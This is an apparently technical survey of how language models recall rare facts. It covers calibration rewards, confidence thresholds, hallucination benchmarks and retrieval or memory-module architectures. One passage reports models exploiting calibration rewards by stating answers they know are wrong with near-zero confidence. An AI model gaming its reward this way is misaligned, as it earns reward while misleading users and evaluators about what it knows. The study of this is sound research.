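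A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on mathematics had, without further training, a calibration error on SimpleQA comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This calibration helps avoid false statements, but a small model can be well calibrated on obscure questions mainly by assigning low confidence to almost every answer. A confidence threshold would then reject nearly all of its answers, including the correct ones.

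The choice of penalty matters most when the chance of being right is low. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence. Adding it to the reward for correctness gives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a model has a 30% chance of naming Holdner's birthday correctly, its expected reward for giving its best guess with 30% confidence is −0.31. It could get almost zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with almost no confidence. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 65%, so this reward discourages attempts at the rare facts that a model is least likely to recall.

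Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed models exploiting rewards of this kind on some questions in practical datasets. They worked out which rewards are safe. If f(q) is the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, the conditions are

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0, and f ≥ g as q approaches 0

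For RLCR, both fractions equal −2, so it passes, but doubling its Brier penalty would break the last condition. Tan and colleagues also found that safe rewards can make models overconfident or underconfident, depending on which error the rewards penalize more. A reward that favours underconfidence could lower the model's confidence in true rare facts below a threshold that they should pass. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and also has the model state how confident it is in its reasoning. This addition may help less with facts that the model either recalls or doesn't.

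### One threshold applied to 100 rare facts

A threshold can discard most of a model's rare knowledge even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model produces these answers to 100 questions about rare facts:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The model has the right answer to 37 questions. What users see depends on the threshold:

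| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 37 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer above 50% | 21 | 9 | 70 | 16 |
| Answer above 75% | 9 | 1 | 90 | 28 |
| Answer above 75%, with a better confidence estimate | 18 | 2 | 80 | 19 |

The 75% threshold prevents all but one of the false answers but also withholds 28 of the 37 right ones. The loss is much smaller for common facts. If the same model answered 80 common questions with 90% confidence and 20 with 60%, it would get 84 right, and with the threshold it would still give 72 of those answers. It would keep 86% of its right answers about common facts, compared with 24% for rare ones.

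The 75% threshold may still be right. If each error loses 3 points, it scores 6, while the 50% threshold scores 21 − 27, or −6. Wu and colleagues count a model as too cautious only if the share of declined questions it would have got right exceeds the threshold. Here that share is 28 out of 90, or 31%, so the model passes their test even though it withholds most of the rare facts it could have given.

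The last row shows the only way to keep more true answers without accepting a higher error rate. A better estimate splits the 20 answers at 60% into ten at 90% and ten at 30%. Users get twice as many right answers, although the model has learned no new facts. A probe or a measure of agreement between samples might provide this better estimate, and so might a curvature score if it can distinguish true rare facts from false ones. But none of these can overcome Guo and Li's limit on what the weights alone can distinguish.

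A model's confidence in a weakly stored fact may also vary with the wording of the question. If it is 80% sure of Holdner's birthday with one wording and 70% sure with another, a model with a 75% threshold will give the date to one user and withhold it from the next. Averaging its confidence over several wordings would at least make its behaviour consistent.

### Right answers behind "unsure"

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, tested whether "unsure" can hide knowledge. They told nine open models to say "unsure" if they didn't know an answer. When a model did so, the researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from its most probable next tokens, put the best remaining one into the prompt and let the model finish. These are the percentages of right answers for Llama-3 70B, the model with the largest gains on DBpedia, a collection of facts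 drawn from Wikipedia. IMDB covers films:

| Questions | Most popular subjects | Middle | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, "unsure" allowed | 11.2 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| DBpedia, "unsure" removed | 23.0 | 18.1 | 12.7 |
| IMDB, "unsure" allowed | 19.1 | 18.6 | 4.3 |
| IMDB, "unsure" removed | 25.4 | 24.0 | 4.9 |

On DBpedia, models that could say "unsure" gave only about half of the right answers that this procedure could produce. The gain was largest for popular subjects in absolute terms, but relative to the number of right answers already given, it was larger for the least popular subjects than for the most popular in eight of the nine models. On the film questions, however, removing "unsure" recovered almost no right answers about obscure films.

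The experiment is weak evidence that the models should have answered. Tao and colleagues don't report how many uninformative responses the filter turned into false answers. More than half of Llama-3 8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative, and the filter raised its accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, so fewer than 8% of those responses can have become right answers. If most of the others became false answers, declining was usually the better choice, and the task is to find the few questions the model should have answered. Tao and colleagues present the filter as a way to study models, not as something to deploy.

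They also report that the right answer is very often among a model's 100 most probable tokens. This is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because they count any token that shares three consecutive characters with the answer as a match.

### How leading models behave

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining costs nothing. Its hallucination rate answers another question, namely how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

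hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. Both figures are possible because the hallucination rate applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Accuracy can conceal large differences. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% right, but their hallucination rates of 64% and 81% imply about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. In the spring of 2026, accuracy and net score ranked two leading models in opposite orders. The last three columns below follow from the published scores, which are rounded:

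| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy. Per 100 questions, it gave two more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but also 15 more wrong ones. The extra right answers are worth that only if a wrong answer does very little harm.

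The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is no higher than the third-best result, 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Users who need to avoid errors might prefer Gemini 4, while those who can check the answers would find more facts with Fable 5.2.

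A low hallucination rate alone is easy to achieve, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model with about a billion parameters can't have stored many of the facts tested, so it must have declined most of the questions.

Artificial Analysis publishes its results by field and, for software questions, by programming language, but not by how often each fact appears in text. The rise from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 could come from rarer facts, better access to fairly common ones, or both. A table of right, wrong and declined answers at each level of frequency would show whether a model declines mainly on rare facts.

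### Choosing when to answer

Having the model decline whenever its confidence falls below a single threshold for all questions is the easiest policy to run, but it loses the most rare facts. It works for rare facts only if the model's confidence is calibrated on them specifically and separates right answers about them from wrong ones. Developers should choose the threshold by testing on rare questions, since common ones will dominate any ordinary sample.

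Setting thresholds by domain or stakes makes more sense than setting them by rarity. If a right answer is worth v points and a wrong one costs k, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

k / (k + v)

With v = 1 and k = 3, the threshold is again 75%. The formula doesn't depend on rarity, so lowering the threshold for all rare facts would just allow more errors. But some rare facts are worth more because the user can't easily find them elsewhere. If a right answer is worth 3 points, the threshold falls to 50%. In the example of 100 questions, answering above 50% then scores 63 − 27 = 36, compared with 24 for answering above 75%. For a rare drug's side effect, a right answer may be very valuable and a wrong one very harmful, so setting the threshold requires judging the possible harm, not just labelling the question "medical".

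This policy requires the system to recognize the stakes and act on them. Wu and colleagues tried to teach a model to follow stated thresholds and failed, which is a reason to apply the threshold outside the model. Kalai and colleagues' tests also suggest that a simple external check can help. Each domain would still need enough rare questions with known answers to show that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy there as in other domains.

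A model that states its uncertainty doesn't have to choose between answering and declining. It could reply that Holdner was probably born on 1 April but that it is only 60% sure. In the example, showing every answer with at least 40% confidence would give users 33 of the 37 right answers and 27 wrong ones, each marked with its chance of being right. For someone who can check an obituary, that is much more useful than 90 refusals. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to longer answers by highlighting individual doubtful claims, so that the model needn't withhold a whole biography because of one uncertain date. The policy depends on users noticing and understanding the warning, and it is a poor choice where software acts on the answer automatically. It also fails if the model is as overconfident about rare facts as the models Zong and colleagues measured, because a false date marked 90% may do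 more harm than an unmarked one.

A less specific answer can sometimes be both true and useful. If a model has narrowed Holdner's birthday to the days around 1 April, it could say that she was born in early spring. To do this well, it needs a confidence estimate for each level of detail, so that it can give the most precise answer it can support. The information it has stored must also allow a usable answer. Five bits might narrow a birthday to 11 dates, but these only make a sensible answer if they are close together rather than scattered over the year. The approach suits birthplaces and dates of historical events better than telephone numbers or drug doses, where an approximate answer is worthless or dangerous.

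Tests do little to reward a model for giving a less precise answer when it can't give the full one. AA-Omniscience doesn't count a partly right answer as a hallucination, but doesn't count it as accurate either. A developer who wants models to keep partial knowledge of rare facts would have to give some credit for a true but less precise answer. That credit would have to be smaller than the credit for a full answer, or models would learn to give vague answers even when they could give the exact date.

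## Storing rare facts outside the general-purpose weights

A model that has narrowed Mia Holdner's birthday to 11 dates could look up her obituary instead of giving a vague answer or declining. Its weights would then need only the skills to find and read the page. Some designs also separate rare facts from general skills during training, so developers can remove or update the facts without damaging the skills.

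### Fetching a page

The usual form of retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program splits a collection such as Wikipedia into short passages. When a user asks a question, the program ranks the passages by the words they share with the question, or by how close they are to it in meaning, and puts the top few into the prompt.

Guo and Li's storage limit applies only to information stored in the weights. If a model has stored 5 of the 8.5 bits in Holdner's birthday, the obituary in the prompt supplies the other 3.5. A text collection also keeps the date exactly after a single appearance, whereas a model may need hundreds of repetitions to store it in its weights. However, the right page can still be harder to find when the fact is rare.

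*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced the PopQA questions and tested ten models on them. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on these questions than GPT-3 without retrieval. But retrieval could make large models less accurate on popular subjects, because the retrieved paragraph was sometimes misleading.

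Suppose, for example, that answers based on a retrieved paragraph are right 60% of the time for every subject. Retrieval then triples accuracy on subjects where the model's memory is right 20% of the time, but lowers it on subjects where memory is right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore tried retrieving only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

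The paper also predicted that even the largest practical models would recall few long-tail facts. That now looks too pessimistic. Calderon and colleagues reported that GPT-5, without thinking, recalled about 48% of the WikiProfile facts from the least-viewed pages, though WikiProfile's facts are probably easier than PopQA's.

Small models gain a great deal from retrieval. In *Co-LMLM*, Yair Feldman, Linxi Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM2, an open model with 360 million parameters, on 1,399 PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month. Four retrieved passages raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 36.9%. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 52.2%. A model this small stores so few facts that retrieved text usually helps even with common ones.

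The collection that passages are drawn from also matters. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model passages from ordinary web pages, and its average score on tests of specific knowledge fell from 46.9% to 46.1%. Using passages from Wikipedia instead raised the score to 49.2%.

### Leaving looked-up facts out of the loss

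RAG supplies retrieved text to a model that already uses part of its storage for facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Their models are now usually called limited-memory language models.

GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark facts in a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries such as "Mia Holdner, birth date: 1 April". Each marked fact in the training text comes with a lookup and the value it returns. The loss skips the returned value, so training doesn't push the model to store it in its weights. Unlike the goldfish loss, this method gives the model another way to get the skipped tokens. To retrieve a fact, the trained model writes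 a lookup, and the system inserts the value from the closest matching entry.

Zhao and colleagues had a 382-million-parameter model write biographies, then checked each claim. They found support for 31.9% of its claims with the database on and 12.8% with it off, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B.

Those lookups only worked for facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The successor, Co-LMLM, stores short stretches of text instead. When the model produces a special marker, the system takes the model's internal state at that point as the query and returns the stored text that matches it best. These are the percentages of right answers for models with 360 million parameters, including the 1,399 PopQA questions about rare subjects:

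| Setup | PopQA, rare subjects | SimpleQA Verified | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.9 | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 33.9 | 15.3 | 42.5 |
| Co-LMLM | 50.6 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 51.8 | 27.8 | 48.8 |
| Co-LMLM, database off | 17.3 | 0.5 | 9.2 |

Co-LMLM's lead over RAG is largest on rare subjects, but the RAG system was a basic one that matched words against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Better search might close much of the gap.

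The last row shows that without its database, Co-LMLM answered only half as many TriviaQA questions as the ordinary model, but did almost as well on rare subjects. The gap there was small because the ordinary model had stored hardly any rare facts. A frontier model that would otherwise store many in its weights would lose much more whenever its database was unavailable.

On five tests of common sense and elementary science, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model averaged 55.0%. Moving facts out of the general-purpose weights therefore did no visible harm to general ability, but none of these tests requires long chains of reasoning.

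A developer can remove a fact from such a system by deleting its entry, without retraining. This suits private data better than any of the weight edits, if the weights haven't also stored the fact. They could store facts that the automatic marking misses. In a check of 25 documents, it missed 19 of 723 facts. A missed birthday, for example, would stay in the ordinary training text instead of going into the database.

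### Neurons reserved for particular texts

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, keep everything inside the network but steer repeated text into neurons that a developer can switch off. In their first experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer were active for every text. The rest formed a pool, and each text's identifier switched on the same selection from the pool whenever the text appeared.

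The training procedure doesn't specify what to store in the pool. The shared neurons learn a repeated text and then partly lose it while training on other texts. The pool neurons selected for that text are off for most other texts, so they retain it. Once they fit the text well, its loss is low, so further training does little to store it in the shared neurons too. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

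In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and unseen ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. But the method relies on recognizing copies of the same text. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when half were.

These experiments measured the loss on whole stories and did not test factual recall or reasoning. A birthday stored in the pool would presumably disappear when the pool is switched off, so this version suppresses rare facts unless something can switch the right neurons back on.

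A year later, the same researchers built this into a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*). Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article used its own combination of 100 neurons from the pool. A random-number generator derived each combination from the article's title, so the system didn't need to store the combinations.

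Recall was tested by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of plausible wrong ones. Replacing an article's neurons with those of the most similar other article made the model lose most of the facts that appeared only in the first article, but facts that appeared in several articles were largely unaffected. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Scores on general language tests matched those of a standard model.

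This is good evidence that training can separate facts with a single source from shared knowledge and keep both usable. But the researchers told the system which article's neurons to switch on. Someone who asks for Holdner's birthday won't name the obituary, so the system would first have to find the right source, as a search engine does. The model also trained on Wikipedia seven times, so even single-source facts were repeated.

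### Blocks of parameters fetched by topic

To solve the problem of choosing a source, Pouransari and colleagues at Apple use broader topics. They sorted 3.2 billion web pages into 16 clusters by meaning, then divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on, for a total of four levels. Clusters have their own blocks of extra MLP neurons, except that the finest level had none in the main experiments. For each question, the system finds the nearest cluster at the top level, then the nearest one inside it, and so on, and attaches those clusters' blocks to a small general-purpose model.

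The general-purpose model trains on every page, but each block trains only on pages from its own cluster, so unrelated text can't overwrite what the block has learned. A model with 1.4 billion parameters fetched 153 million more from a bank of 21.1 billion.

The test of rare facts was recalling the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the 20% of elements that appear least often in the training text, accuracy rose from 17% to 83%. However, even obscure elements appear on far more web pages than Holdner does. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on different data, already got 96.6% of all the elements right, and adding memory blocks made no difference.

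On broader tests of specific knowledge, the score rose from 49.7% to 54.9% with memory blocks. The model with memory blocks had also trained for twice as long, so Pouransari and colleagues tested it with one generic block of the same size in place of the fetched ones. It then scored 51.3%, so fetching the right blocks accounted for 3.6 points of the gain. On tests of reading and everyday knowledge, the model did almost equally well with fetched blocks (64.5%) and the generic block (64.4%). They left improving the model's reasoning to future work.

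One comparison supports the idea that moving facts out of the general-purpose weights makes room for other things. A 410-million-parameter model trained alongside the memory bank and using the generic block scored 55.5% on reading and everyday knowledge, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model with the same amount of training. The generic block made the first model about 12% larger, though, which may explain some of the difference.

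Guo and Li's limit still applies to the memory bank, though not to a collection of text, because the bank consists of trained weights. The bank has about 15 times as much room as the general-purpose model and can be kept in slower, cheaper storage. A fact must still appear often enough for training to store it, so the bank may not help with singletons.

### Lookup tables for short phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory module from the AI company DeepSeek. At each token, Engram converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers and fetches the matching rows from large tables of trained values. The model then scales these rows by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context, so it can ignore a row that doesn't fit. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the system can fetch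 rows in advance from a computer's ordinary memory. A table with 100 billion parameters stored there slowed a model by less than 3%.

The first two models in this table have 26.7 billion parameters in total and use the same amount of computation per token. The third adds a larger Engram table:

| Test | No Engram | Engram, same total size | Larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
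| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |

At equal size, a model with the Engram memory module scored 5 points higher on reasoning than one without it but almost the same on PopQA, even though a memory module would seem most useful for facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to layers that Engram frees up. An ordinary model can take about six layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. Engram's tables supply part of that representation early on, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

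When the researchers switched off Engram's tables, the model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81 to 93% on reading tests. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because if the tables help the model recognize names, switching them off would also block access to facts stored elsewhere in the weights. The tiny gain on PopQA suggests that Engram, at least at this size, adds few rare facts.

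### When a lookup fails

Yair Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to the PopQA questions about rare subjects and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the lookup returned the wrong text. When asked who directed *The Photo*, the system retrieved a cinematographer's name and facts about a photographic magazine. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it returned Bob Woodward, who wrote one of at least five books with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Rare subjects are prone to such mix-ups because a better-known person or work with the same name is usually easier to find.

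In another 12 cases, the model never looked up the fact it needed. For example, when asked for the screenwriter of the film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose more on TriviaQA, from 36.9% to 43.3%.

A model could instead search only when its confidence is low. This requires its confidence to be well calibrated on rare facts, where Zong and colleagues found calibration to be worst. A model that assigns 90% confidence to a false birthday won't search for the true one. Searching whenever a question concerns an obscure subject would be safer, and the popularity threshold from 2022 was a simple version of this.

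A system also needs a rule for lookups that find nothing. In that case, Co-LMLM falls back on its weights, but with the database off it answered only about 17% of the rare questions correctly. Declining to answer such questions would avoid many false answers.

A successful lookup can still return a false answer. If the obituary misprints Holdner's birthday, a database will store the wrong date exactly as printed. Retrieval makes the error easier to catch, since the system can show its source and compare it with others. But a singleton has no second source to compare, and if ten websites copied the obituary, their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

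Fetching the wrong memory block may do less harm than fetching the wrong page. When Apple's system fetched blocks from clusters other than the nearest, overall performance was no worse than without memory. A block contains no readable text, so the model can't simply repeat a sentence from it, but a user can't check it either.

### Can a model with few facts search well?

The strongest arguments for pairing a small reasoning model with an external store of facts are that it uses fewer computing resources and gives its owner more control. Pouransari and colleagues point out that a phone assistant doesn't need to keep Einstein's birthday in fast memory at all times. An external store can also hold a fact that appeared only once in the training data, and its owner can correct or delete that fact. Karpathy's proposed "cognitive core", a model that would reason well but store fewer facts, would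 have these advantages.

But using a search engine takes knowledge too. A model that doesn't know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug may search under one name and miss a side effect reported under the other. A model looking up Mia Holdner may find an obituary for someone else with that name, and it can't tell that this is the wrong person if it doesn't know that the school mentioned there closed before the right Mia was born. Frequent facts like the drug's two names are easy to keep in the weights, but a detail such as the school's closing date may itself be rare.

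*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) gives a further reason not to remove facts completely. In its experiments, a mixture of single facts and worked reasoning could train a small model better than either alone. Its analysis of a simplified model shows that longer chains of reasoning can require a larger share of single facts. The reasoning used these facts, so the result is weak evidence about facts it doesn't use, such as a stranger's birthday.

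There is little direct evidence on searching. Zhao and colleagues observed that small models with RAG often use retrieved text poorly and that irrelevant passages can distract them. Small models differ from large ones in reasoning as well as knowledge, so a lack of facts may not be the cause. Co-LMLM misused a correctly retrieved fact in only 1 of the 45 errors, but it receives a short answer and never has to choose between conflicting pages. Merullo's edited model still did well on open-book questions, but the prompt already contained the right page.

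No published experiment appears to isolate how facts stored in a model's weights affect its use of search. One could train two models of the same size on the same text, leaving the facts out of the loss for only one, and check that they reason equally well on problems that need no outside knowledge. Both would then use the same search engine to answer questions about obscure people, with some false pages planted among the results. Comparing the number of useful searches and the share of false pages each model accepted as true would show how much the missing facts impair search. Restoring only the common facts to the model that lacked them would show whether those are enough for it to search well. If so, developers could keep common knowledge in the weights and move most rare facts out.
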